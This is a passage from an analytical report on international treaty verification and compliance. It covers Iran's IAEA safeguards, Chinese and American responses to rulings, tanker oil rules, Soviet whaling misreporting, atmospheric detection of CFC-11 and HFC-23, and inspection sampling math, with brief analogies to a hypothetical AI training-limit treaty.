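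The September 2025 edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began on 13 June. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, that would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The day before the attack, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the 13th. A year later, they still did not know the plant's exact location.

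Commercial satellite images have filled only a few of these gaps. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

In Cairo in September 2025, the IAEA and Iran agreed on a procedure for new inspections. Iran formally ended the agreement in November, after the agency's governing board passed a resolution critical of Iran. Iran's foreign minister said the resolution had disrupted cooperation, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement before then.

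In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency replied that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, later said that safe access to the bombed facilities was impossible, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

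Safety is a plausible reason to keep inspectors out of a wrecked enrichment plant. In the months before the June 2026 report, inspectors also could not visit the ten facilities outside Bushehr that the IAEA lists as undamaged in June 2025, where safety is a weaker reason. Iran did admit them to Bushehr in June 2026, although it had reported attacks on the site in March and April. Bushehr is a power station that uses Russian fuel, so an inspection there reveals little about enrichment. Iran's choice of sites looks deliberate, but it does not show that Iran is building a weapon. A government that has been bombed twice may also fear that inspections will help its enemies choose targets, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described.

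Other governments have struggled to find a further penalty. Britain, France and Germany had already used the deal's "snapback" procedure in August 2025 to bring back United Nations sanctions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* explains. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) argued that more than a year of patience had not improved cooperation and that inspectors had recently been given no access.

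When the Council met in October, Russia and China opposed putting the subject on the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. They lost that procedural vote, but they can veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran was already under sanctions and at war, so a referral could add little further pressure.

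Iran allowed another visit to Bushehr in September. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November the IAEA still could not conclude that all declared material remained in peaceful use, and that it suggested Iran readmit inspectors gradually. Iran's president has said that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Iran can now bargain with access that the safeguards agreement already requires it to give.

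### China's record

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 and has usually changed the disputed measure after losing a case. In 2014 it lost a dispute over its export quotas and duties on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China had argued that the limits conserved a scarce resource, a reason trade law sometimes accepts. The WTO's judges rejected that defence, and China removed the quotas and duties in 2015.

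China gave up fairly little by complying this way. A state that loses at the WTO must change its conduct within a reasonable period but normally owes nothing for the harm it has already done, so China could restrict exports for years and then comply. American officials also complain about subsidies and informal pressure on foreign companies, which are much harder to challenge in a single case. China maintains that it has fully kept the promises it made when it joined.

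China responded very differently to a ruling on the South China Sea. The Philippines brought the case in 2013 under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both states had ratified. China refused to take part. In July 2016 the tribunal held that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources across most of the sea and that it had violated Philippine rights.

China called the award null and void. It argued that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, and about maritime boundaries, which China had lawfully excluded from compulsory settlement in 2006. It also argued that the Philippines had agreed to settle the matter by negotiation. The tribunal had already rejected these objections for the claims it decided, and its award was binding under the convention. A few months later China let Filipino fishermen return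 to Scarborough Shoal, as the award implied it should, but attributed this to better relations. Its coastguard later blocked them again.

In arms control, China has mostly avoided the deepest commitments. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state and sets no ceiling on its arsenal, though it requires every party to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. China argues that the states with the largest arsenals must cut first. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

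Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but announced no talks on limits. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has never accepted a limit, so its record here is little evidence of how it would behave under one.

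### The American record

How the United States responds to losing a trade dispute has depended a good deal on who won. In 2003 it lost a dispute over steel tariffs and removed them within weeks, after the European Union threatened to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies and threatened retaliation worth about $829 million in 2010. The United States kept most of the subsidies for several more years and instead paid Brazil $147 million a year at first, then $300 million in a final settlement in 2014. Antigua and Barbuda won a case over American restrictions on online gambling and received permission to retaliate by $21 million a year, but the United States left the restrictions in place.

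The United States has also weakened the system that produces such rulings. It blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's Appellate Body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019. It argued that the judges had exceeded their mandate and created obligations that members had never accepted. A losing state can now appeal to a body that does not function, so the ruling never becomes binding. The United States did this after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, arguing that each state decides for itself what its national security requires. China did the same in 2023, after losing a case over its retaliation against those tariffs.

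The best-known American refusal to obey a court came in the Nicaragua case. Nicaragua sued in 1984 over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of its harbours. Three days earlier, the United States had tried to exclude Central American disputes from its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, although it had promised six months' notice of any such change. The United States argued that the court lacked jurisdiction, that an ongoing armed conflict was a matter for the Security Council, and that it was helping to defend El Salvador. It stopped taking part after losing on jurisdiction.

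In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for full compliance and never paid. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after a change of government.

When a treaty no longer suits it, the United States often leaves openly. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, relying on clauses that allowed withdrawal after six months' notice. These exits were lawful, so they are not violations, but they still matter to a partner that needs a commitment to last. The United States also missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying its chemical weapons, but it reported the delay, kept admitting inspectors, and finished in 2023.

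### Whether powerful states select more freely

Power clearly helped the United States in the Nicaragua case, because the country could veto the response. Power also helps explain why Antigua got nothing while the European Union got its way within weeks. The earlier finding that powerful member states break European Union law most often also suggests that power matters.

But less powerful states also select openly, as Iran has for years. Colombia refused to apply a 2012 International Court of Justice judgment on its maritime boundary with Nicaragua, saying that its constitution required a treaty first, and the court found in 2022 that it had violated Nicaragua's rights. Powerful states sometimes give way, as the United States did over steel. The deciding factor seems to be how much the injured party and its allies can do in response, which depends on the forum as well as on overall power.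 A weak state with an ally on the Security Council may face less pressure there than a strong state faces from a large trading partner.

Counts of violations also understate the advantage of powerful states, which can insist on shallow obligations or easy exits and then have less need to violate a treaty. At Shenzhen, the three presidents pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts, although the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. None of their countries belongs to that court.

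### Whether a record carries over between fields

China and the United States have both usually responded to trade rulings when the other side could retaliate, but both have rejected rulings that they thought threatened their security or territory. In this small sample, the subject of a ruling predicts conduct better than the country does, which suggests that respect for law is not a general trait of governments.

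In October 1984 the United States accepted the International Court of Justice's ruling on its boundary with Canada in the Gulf of Maine, while contesting the same court's jurisdiction over Nicaragua's claims. It had agreed with Canada to submit the boundary dispute, and the stakes were mainly fish and possible oil. Russia's record on arms control also varies. It allegedly tested a banned missile in secret while still a party to the INF Treaty, yet in the same years it met New START's limits and admitted inspectors. Russia wanted the missile, whereas New START's limits roughly suited its plans and also restrained the United States.

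George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations. A government that breaks a burdensome environmental promise may still be a reliable ally, because the two commitments have different burdens and benefits. The cases here fit that view, but they are famous disputes, not a random sample. Simmons's study of currency restrictions also found that governments with a reputation for the rule of law at home complied more often, so some general trait may affect compliance too.

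A state's past record is most informative when the old and new obligations are similarly burdensome, and when other states can detect and respond to breaches in similar ways. China's compliance in removing its rare-earth quotas and its rejection of the 2016 award are therefore both weak evidence of whether it would keep a limit on training AI models. The same is true of the United States' record on Nicaragua and steel. Governments may still judge a rival by its whole record, so a reputation for breaking promises can prevent an agreement even if it is a poor predictor of compliance with the new obligation.

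## What happened when monitoring changed: whaling, oil pollution and ozone

Russia behaved differently under the INF Treaty and New START, but its interests and what other states could observe also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of monitoring. Three environmental agreements come closer to a natural experiment because monitoring varied more than the parties or their interests did. Two rules against oil pollution applied to the same tankers, foreign observers boarded Soviet whaling ships after decades without them, and scientists measured gases in air that had just crossed the countries producing them. Each case still leaves open whether monitoring changed conduct or only revealed it.

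### Oil tankers: discharges and equipment

A tanker that has delivered its cargo is too light to sail safely, so the crew takes on sea water as ballast. For much of the twentieth century, crews pumped this water into the empty cargo tanks, where it mixed with leftover oil. They had to remove the dirty water before loading again, and the cheapest way was to pump it into the sea. A 1954 convention limited how much oil the water could contain near coasts. Amendments agreed in 1969 also limited the oil a tanker could discharge on each ballast voyage to one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity.

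Governments urged captains to respect these limits but could seldom check whether they did. A discharge lasted a few hours, often at night and far from land, and it was hard to prove which ship had left a slick. Even with good evidence, a coastal state usually had to ask the ship's flag state to prosecute, and many flag states had little interest in doing so. Oil industry surveys in the 1970s found average discharges several times higher than the 1969 limit.

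In 1973 and 1978 governments agreed on MARPOL, a new treaty that kept limits on discharges but also required equipment. Large new tankers had to have segregated ballast tanks, which never carry oil. Many also needed crude oil washing, which sprays the tank walls with cargo oil during unloading so that most of the residue goes ashore. By the early 1990s, well over 90 per cent of the tankers covered had the equipment required for their age and size.

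*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compares compliance with the two rules. Both applied to the same countries over the same period, and tanker owners had strong economic reasons to break both. Mitchell therefore attributes the much better compliance with the equipment rule to its design.

One advantage of the equipment rule is that inspectors can find a missing ballast tank at any port call, whereas a discharge at sea can be seen only while it is happening or shortly afterwards. If a tanker makes ten port calls a year and each has a one-in-five chance of inspection, the chance that it is inspected at least once that year is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89.

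An owner who wanted to leave out the tanks would also have needed the cooperation of the shipbuilder, the insurer and the classification society (a private body that certifies ships). A captain could dump oily water without their cooperation. In other work from the same year, Mitchell (1994) describes successful oil rules as having "coerced compliance by preventing most violations", which is different from catching violators afterwards.

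MARPOL also made punishment more credible. A port could detain a tanker that lacked the required equipment without waiting for the flag state to act, and an idle tanker costs its owner a great deal. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of easier detection. In practice, detection and punishment are hard to separate, because a port can only detain a ship for a violation its inspectors can establish.

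Another possible explanation is American power. Mitchell (1993) describes that leadership on oil pollution passed from Britain to the United States, which wanted stronger protection and had far more influence over other countries. American pressure probably helped get the equipment rule adopted, and the United States may have cared more about enforcing it than discharge limits. But pressure alone would not have made discharges at sea easier to trace.

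Cost also explains part of the result. Crude oil washing saves cargo that the owner can sell, so some owners might have installed it anyway. Segregated ballast tanks are harder to explain this way, because they take up space and make a ship more expensive to build.

This rule clearly changed conduct, since owners built different ships, but it is less certain how much oil it kept out of the sea. Crews could still discharge oily water from cleaning their cargo tanks, but a ship with separate ballast tanks produces much less oily water. The equipment therefore gave crews less reason to break the discharge limit, which remained hard to check.

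### Soviet whaling before and after observers

The 1946 whaling convention allowed its members to set catch limits, seasons and minimum whale lengths, and to protect rare species. For more than twenty years, each government inspected its own ships and reported its own catch. The Soviet Union regularly submitted false figures and kept the true ones secret for use by its own scientists and planners.

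The secret Soviet records became available after the Cold War. Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough* uses them to estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and failed to report almost 179,000 of them. In the Antarctic, the fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported 2,710. They also killed 3,368 southern right whales, a fully protected species, but reported four.

Some official figures were too high. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell found in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* that the fleets invented catches of legal species to account for products from protected ones. But the fleets reported catches of several less important species correctly, and usually gave the true positions of their factory ships. An outsider who checked only those parts of the reports would have found little wrong.

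The Soviet planning system provided the main motive for illegal whaling. Crews could earn bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary by meeting production targets, and officials often raised the next target to match the last catch. In 1966, government inspectors aboard one fleet recorded that 73 per cent of its catch broke the rules and that the fleet had still missed its target. These inspectors knew about the violations, but they answered to the same government that set the targets.

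Other countries were suspicious. Humpback numbers off eastern Australia and New Zealand collapsed in the early 1960s, and land-based whaling stations had to close. Soviet fleets returned two numbered tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks, but claimed to have found them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Nobody made a formal accusation. The convention had no procedure for reporting another member's violations, and Norway feared that an accusation would drive the Soviet Union out.

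Norway proposed international observers in 1954, but the scheme did not begin until 1972. The Soviet Union delayed it for years, often with help from Japan, and a secret Soviet report from 1961 shows why. In it, officials said they expected humpbacks to disappear from the catch once observers arrived. They also cited an estimate that 60 per cent of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken illegally, and said that all of this illegal killing would have to stop. The report is unusually direct evidence that officials expected monitoring to change their own side's behaviour.

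The North Pacific figures for sperm whales, the main target there, seem at first to show that they were right:

| Year | True Soviet catch | Reported catch |
|---|---|---|
| **1968** | 11,540 | 9,542 |
| **1970** | 9,095 | 8,585 |
| **1971** | 5,641 | 5,525 |
| **1972 (observers begin)** | 1,642 | 1,736 |
| **1974** | 3,965 | 3,965 |
| **1975** | 3,739 | 3,748 |
| **1976** | 3,671 | 3,671 |

However, most of the gap had closed before the observers came. The fleets' larger deception in 1970 and 1971 was misreporting the whales' sex. They killed 9,011 females and reported 1,789. The rules had also changed. The Soviet Union received a national quota in 1971, and in 1972 the International Whaling Commission reduced the minimum length for sperm whales, which made many smaller females legal to catch. Whales were also scarcer, and *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic,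 1947-1972* notes that the damage to whale populations was already severe when the observer scheme began.

The Antarctic is a better test. Whalers there counted catches in "blue whale units", with one unit equal to one blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales. In the last four seasons before observers arrived, the Soviet quota was under 1,000 units a year, but Soviet fleets took between 2,134 and 2,674 units each season. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, these large unrestricted catches stopped when the observer scheme began. Scarcity is a poor explanation for the timing, because the fleets were still catching more than twice their quota in the last season before the scheme, although it may have made the Soviet Union more willing to accept observers.

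The observers did not stop all illegal catches. The Soviet Union and Japan exchanged observers, and each government paid the ones it nominated. In *New data on Soviet blue whale catches in the eastern North Pacific*, Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell describe records of 17 protected blue whales killed between July and September 1972. Japanese observers were aboard both factory ships that could have been involved, but they reported eight undersized whales of other species and no serious violations. Ivashchenko and Clapham say that Japanese observers knew of and were complicit in at least some illegal catches, at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat.

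Japan also hid violations. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared Japan's reports from the Southern Hemisphere with the true records of a Soviet fleet that hunted in similar waters. Between 1960 and 1971, Japanese whalers reported that 98.1 per cent of the female sperm whales they caught met the minimum length of 11.6 metres. In the Soviet records, only 2.8 per cent did. The Japanese reports put almost nine in ten whales between 11.6 and 12 metres, an implausible distribution for any whale population.

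After 1971, the share of female whales in the Japanese catch above the old minimum length fell to 9.1 per cent. This is good evidence that the earlier lengths were false, but not that observers made the crews honest. The minimum length fell to 9.2 metres in the same year, so whalers no longer had much reason to exaggerate. The drop could have come from the new rule, the new observers or both.

The observers probably changed Soviet conduct, mainly by ending the largest excess catches in the Antarctic. They revealed very little about what had happened before they arrived, or even about some of what happened around them. Most of what is known about those events came from Soviet records more than twenty years later.

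### CFC-11: finding a source from air samples

Atmospheric monitoring does not depend on an observer who may have reasons to keep quiet. Manufacturers made insulating foam with CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments required all countries to end almost all production by 2010, and the countries reported that they had. Old foam still leaks the gas, but the leaks should shrink over time.

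In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the American National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had increased by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

The basic calculation treats the atmosphere as a leaking tank. If B is the amount of gas in it and τ is the gas's average lifetime, then

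emissions = yearly change in B + B/τ.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the air contains 5 million tonnes and τ is 50 years. Natural processes then remove 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by 45,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 55,000, and if it falls by 32,000, they must have been 68,000. A change in air circulation or in the rate of removal could also slow the decline, so Montzka's team compared the two hemispheres. The difference in concentration between north and south had grown, which pointed to new emissions in the north.

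To find the region, scientists used inverse modelling. A station measures short peaks above the normal background level. Researchers then run a weather model backwards to estimate where the air had been in the preceding days and how strongly emissions from each place would have affected the reading. They look for the map of emissions that best fits all the readings.

For example, suppose air on Monday has crossed only region A, and each unit emitted there raises the reading by 2. A peak of 6 means that A emits 3 units. On Tuesday the air has crossed both A and B, and each unit from B raises the reading by 1. If the peak is 8, A accounts for 6 of it and B must emit 2 units. In a real study there are thousands of readings, many regions and errors in both the measurements and the weather model. Researchers therefore usually start from a prior estimate of emissions and let the data correct it,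 giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain:

minimise (y − Hx)ᵀR⁻¹(y − Hx) + (x − x₀)ᵀP⁻¹(x − x₀).

Here y is the set of readings, x the unknown emissions, H the effect of each region on each reading and x₀ the prior estimate. R and P describe the uncertainty in the readings and the prior estimate, respectively.

In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol applied this approach to data from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Much of eastern China's increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

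The method works only where the wind carries air from the source to a station. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia*, a study of another restricted gas, notes that Gosan mostly detects emissions from the east of China, while India, Russia and South America are poorly monitored. Its two models broadly agreed, but one gave notably higher estimates in 2013 and 2015. More stations help, as in *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, which used two sites in Zhejiang province that were more sensitive than Gosan to emissions from several nearby provinces.

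Small changes in emissions are especially hard to trace to a region. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* combined four inverse methods and estimated that eastern China's emissions of that gas had risen by 1,000 tonnes a year between 2017 and 2020. But the uncertainty ranged from a fall of 2,900 tonnes to a rise of 3,800, so eastern China could explain all of the global increase or none of it. The CFC-11 signal was much clearer.

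Evidence from inside China also supported the CFC-11 finding. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using the gas in foam. China found some illegal production and increased inspections, but disputed that there was enough to explain the measurements. In 2021 Montzka's team reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level.

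Of the three cases, I think the ozone case best supports the claim that detection changed conduct. The ban stayed the same, and emissions fell soon after the finding became public. China's wider campaign against industrial pollution and changes in the foam market may also have contributed. It is unclear whether the government had tolerated the violation or had failed to control small companies. If it had failed to control them, China had little to lose by stopping them once others had noticed.

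### HFC-23: measured but not yet resolved

HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas, and most of it forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. A factory can destroy the gas, which costs money, or release it. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires parties to destroy it "to the extent practicable" from 2020 or the date they ratify, whichever is later. China and India, which made 75 per cent of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, had already begun programmes to cut emissions.

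Stanley, Say and colleagues calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (2020) that these programmes should have cut global HFC-23 emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Atmospheric measurements showed that emissions rose instead.

The gap has persisted. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, estimate that the world emitted 15,500 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2021, while countries reported only 2,800. They checked whether other industrial processes and chemical reactions in the air could explain the difference, but even high estimates for these sources brought the expected total to only 4,600 tonnes. The most likely explanation is that HCFC-22 factories release more than countries report, though some source may still be missing or badly underestimated.

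China reported destroying 99.8 per cent of the HFC-23 from this process from 2018 onwards. Yet eastern China's measured emissions averaged 5,100 tonnes a year in 2021–2023, close to the 2015 level of 5,800 tonnes. In 2022 the region's emissions were about 4,300 tonnes higher than what China reported for the whole country.

Eastern China accounts for about a third of the global gap. Nobody can locate most of the rest. India reported no emissions in 2021 and 2022 although it has several HCFC-22 factories, and Russia reported about as much as China in 2021. The monitoring network cannot check either country's reports as it has checked China's, so it is unknown whether they are accurate.

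Global HFC-23 emissions fell by 19 per cent between 2019 and 2023, mostly because of a decline in eastern China. Publicity about the gap may have helped, but the Kigali rules came into force over the same years, so the timing does not show how much each contributed. So far, monitoring has mainly revealed the problem. The outcome may differ from that for CFC-11 partly because the obligations differ. Almost any new production of CFC-11 was illegal, whereas HCFC-22 factories may operate lawfully and need only destroy their by-product as far as "practicable". Regional emissions estimates also do not show which factory is responsible.

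### Rewriting an obligation so that others can see it

The tanker case suggests that negotiators can sometimes improve verification by changing what they require, without sending more inspectors. But requiring equipment that inspectors can see helps only if its presence is closely tied to the conduct that matters. Segregated ballast tanks work whenever the ship sails, whereas a machine that destroys HFC-23 has to be kept running, which costs money. Between 2003 and 2014, richer countries paid for such machines at factories in developing countries. An inspector who confirmed that a machine was installed would still not know whether it was running.

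A complete ban can also be easier to check than a limit, because a single example proves a violation. One blue whale on deck is illegal however many other whales the fleet has caught. But an independent observer still has to be there to see it, as the 17 blue whales of 1972 show.

Rules that make compliance easy to see can also burden parties that already comply. A captain who already kept oily water on board gained nothing from having to buy a ship with separate ballast tanks. Negotiators may accept this burden if the original rule is nearly impossible to enforce, but it gives the most compliant parties a reason to object.

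The limit on training runs in the imaginary AI treaty resembles the limit on oil discharges, because both restrict an activity that may be over before anyone looks. A requirement to install certain equipment in every data centre would be easier to check. It might work as well as the ballast tank requirement, but only if the equipment prevented oversized training runs and the operator couldn't switch it off.

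## How often inspection catches a violation: sampling, thresholds and false alarms

An inspector who boards a tanker can hardly overlook a missing ballast tank. Nuclear inspectors have a harder task, because a state may have emptied only five of a thousand similar uranium containers in a store. They seldom have time to measure every container, so they measure a random sample, and the sample's size largely determines how likely they are to detect the violation.

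### How many items to check

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe the IAEA's method in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*. The agency groups similar items and decides what chance of missing a violation it will accept. Suppose a group has N items, the state has falsified d of them, and b is the accepted chance of missing all d. The number of items to check is then approximately

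n = N(1 − b^(1/d)).

If inspectors check n of the N items at random, they miss any given falsified item with probability 1 − n/N, and they miss all d falsified items with probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

Smaller violations take many more checks to find. If inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing a violation among 1,000 items, they need about 109 checks when the state has falsified 20 items, about 370 when it has falsified five, and 900 when it has falsified only one. The approximation behind these figures is good enough for this purpose. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that the exact answer is at most three items lower in all the cases that matter to nuclear inspectors.

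To choose d, inspectors need to know how much material would be dangerous. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope a bomb needs) in highly enriched uranium.

A state can collect one significant quantity in different ways. Imagine a store of 1,000 containers, each with 5 kilograms of uranium-235, and a required detection probability of 90 per cent:

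| What the state removes | Containers affected | Checks needed | Shortage that each check must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything in a container** | 5 | 370 | 100 per cent |
| **A quarter of the contents** | 20 | 109 | 25 per cent |
| **One per cent of the contents** | 500 | 5 | 1 per cent |

Inspectors can find an empty container with a quick test, but detecting a shortage of 1 per cent takes a much more precise measurement. Because they don't know how a state might remove material, they plan many quick checks and a few precise ones. The agency checks uranium oxide powder, for example, for large, medium and very small shortages.

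The calculation assumes that a check always detects a falsified item. If the instrument detects a missing quarter only half the time, 109 checks have about a 67 per cent chance of finding the violation, instead of 90. The method also assumes that all items in a group hold the same amount. If some containers are fuller than others, a state could take 25 kilograms from fewer of them, and the planned sample would be too small. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* models a state that does this.

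The acceptable chance of missing a violation is a policy choice. According to Lee and colleagues, the agency accepts a higher chance in states it considers more credible and at less sensitive facilities. The IAEA gives the example of checking fresh reactor fuel with a detection probability of only 50 per cent for large shortages. In the imaginary store, that would cut the number of checks from 370 to 130 when five containers are empty, which is a sensible saving if the agency has judged the state correctly.

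A sample of declared items, whatever its size, provides no information about undeclared sites like Iraq's, because N includes only what the state has reported. A 90 per cent detection probability for a declared store therefore doesn't mean that inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching the state if it builds a bomb.

### Timely and unpredictable visits

Inspectors also have to find missing material before the state can use it. The IAEA therefore estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 weeks for their pure compounds, 1 to 3 months for either one still inside used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These figures assume the state has already built and tested the factories it needs.

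The faster a state could turn nuclear material into weapon parts, the more often inspectors need to visit. A visit every three months may be enough for low-enriched uranium, but a state could convert stolen plutonium metal well before the next visit. Iran's highly enriched uranium is in the category that would take one to three weeks to convert, and inspectors have been unable to check it for more than a year.

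Frequent visits are of little use if the state knows the dates. Suppose a violation takes 30 days and any inspector who arrives in that time will notice it. Two visits a year on announced dates will miss it, because the state can commit the violation between them. Two visits on random days catch it with a probability of about 0.16, and four with a probability of 0.29. In the earlier deterrence example, with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, a violation stopped being worthwhile when the probability of detection reached 0.25, so four surprise visits would be enough to deter it, but two would not. The IAEA uses short-notice random inspections where conditions in the country allow them.

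Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose inspectors can visit only one of two sites. An undetected violation is worth 20 to the state at site A and 10 at site B, while a detected one leaves it 5 worse off at either. If inspectors always visit A because more is at stake there, the state can safely cheat at B. Their best plan is to visit A with a probability of 0.625, which makes the expected value of cheating about 4.4 at both sites.

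The state has to randomise too, because inspectors would always go to A if they expected a violation there. If the inspectors' loss equals the state's gain, the state does best to choose A only 37.5 per cent of the time, although A is worth twice as much. The state still gains from violating on average, because randomising inspections makes the best use of a single visit but cannot replace a second visit or a heavier penalty.

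### Why most alarms can be false

If violations are rare, most of the sites that even a good test flags can be compliant. Suppose one of 1,000 sites is breaking a treaty, and a test detects a violation 90 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of compliant sites. On average, the test will flag 0.9 violating sites and 49.95 compliant ones. The chance that a flagged site is breaking the treaty is therefore 0.9 divided by 50.85, or less than 2 per cent.

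A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. If inspectors retest only the flagged sites, using an independent method with the same error rates, about 2.5 compliant sites remain flagged on average. A site that fails both tests has about a 24 per cent chance of being in violation, and one that also fails a third has an 85 per cent chance. But requiring every test to agree also means missing more violators. The chance of catching the site in violation falls from 90 per cent to 81 per cent after the second test and 73 per cent after the third.

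This works only if the tests make independent errors. Suppose half of the innocent flagged sites have a permanent feature that sets off both tests, such as an unusual but lawful pattern of power use. About 26 innocent sites then remain flagged after the second test, and the probability of guilt rises only to 3 per cent.

When a seal or camera indicates an anomaly, nuclear inspectors follow up with a different kind of check. The IAEA notes that an anomaly does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, so inspectors measure the material itself to find out.

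Earlier suspicion also affects how likely an alarm is to indicate a real violation. If intelligence already indicates a 10 per cent chance that a site is in violation, a single positive test raises that chance to 67 per cent. A challenge inspection can therefore produce stronger evidence than a routine one with the same instruments, provided the suspicion was well founded.

### Three inspections or seven

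The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections were enough when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions from far away but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, in 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union countered with three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven a year, while the Soviet Union might accept two or three.

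Part of the dispute was over what negotiators had already said to each other. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean recounts a conversation in October 1962 in which the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, asked whether two or three inspections would be acceptable. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later told President Kennedy that Dean had called two to four sufficient, which Dean denied.

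The earlier sampling arithmetic gives some idea of what was at stake. Imagine 50 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them secret tests. If inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise the site of a test, three visits have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 55 per cent chance. If there is only one secret test, the chances fall to 6 per cent with three visits and 14 per cent with seven. If a government needs to face at least a 25 per cent chance of detection to be deterred, either number of visits would deter it from carrying out the five tests, but not from carrying out a single one. In practice, inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors, so the chances of detection would probably be higher with either number of visits.

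Neither side based its position on such a calculation. An article in War on the Rocks calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet Union had to consider what inspectors might learn besides the cause of a tremor, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described.

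In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors took a compromise to Moscow, believed to be 30 inspections spread over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to the press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. With a fixed total instead of a yearly quota, inspectors could save visits for a suspicious year, and the state would not know when they had used up that year's share. The proposal failed. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, so it needed no on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

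### Measuring explosions against a 150-kiloton limit

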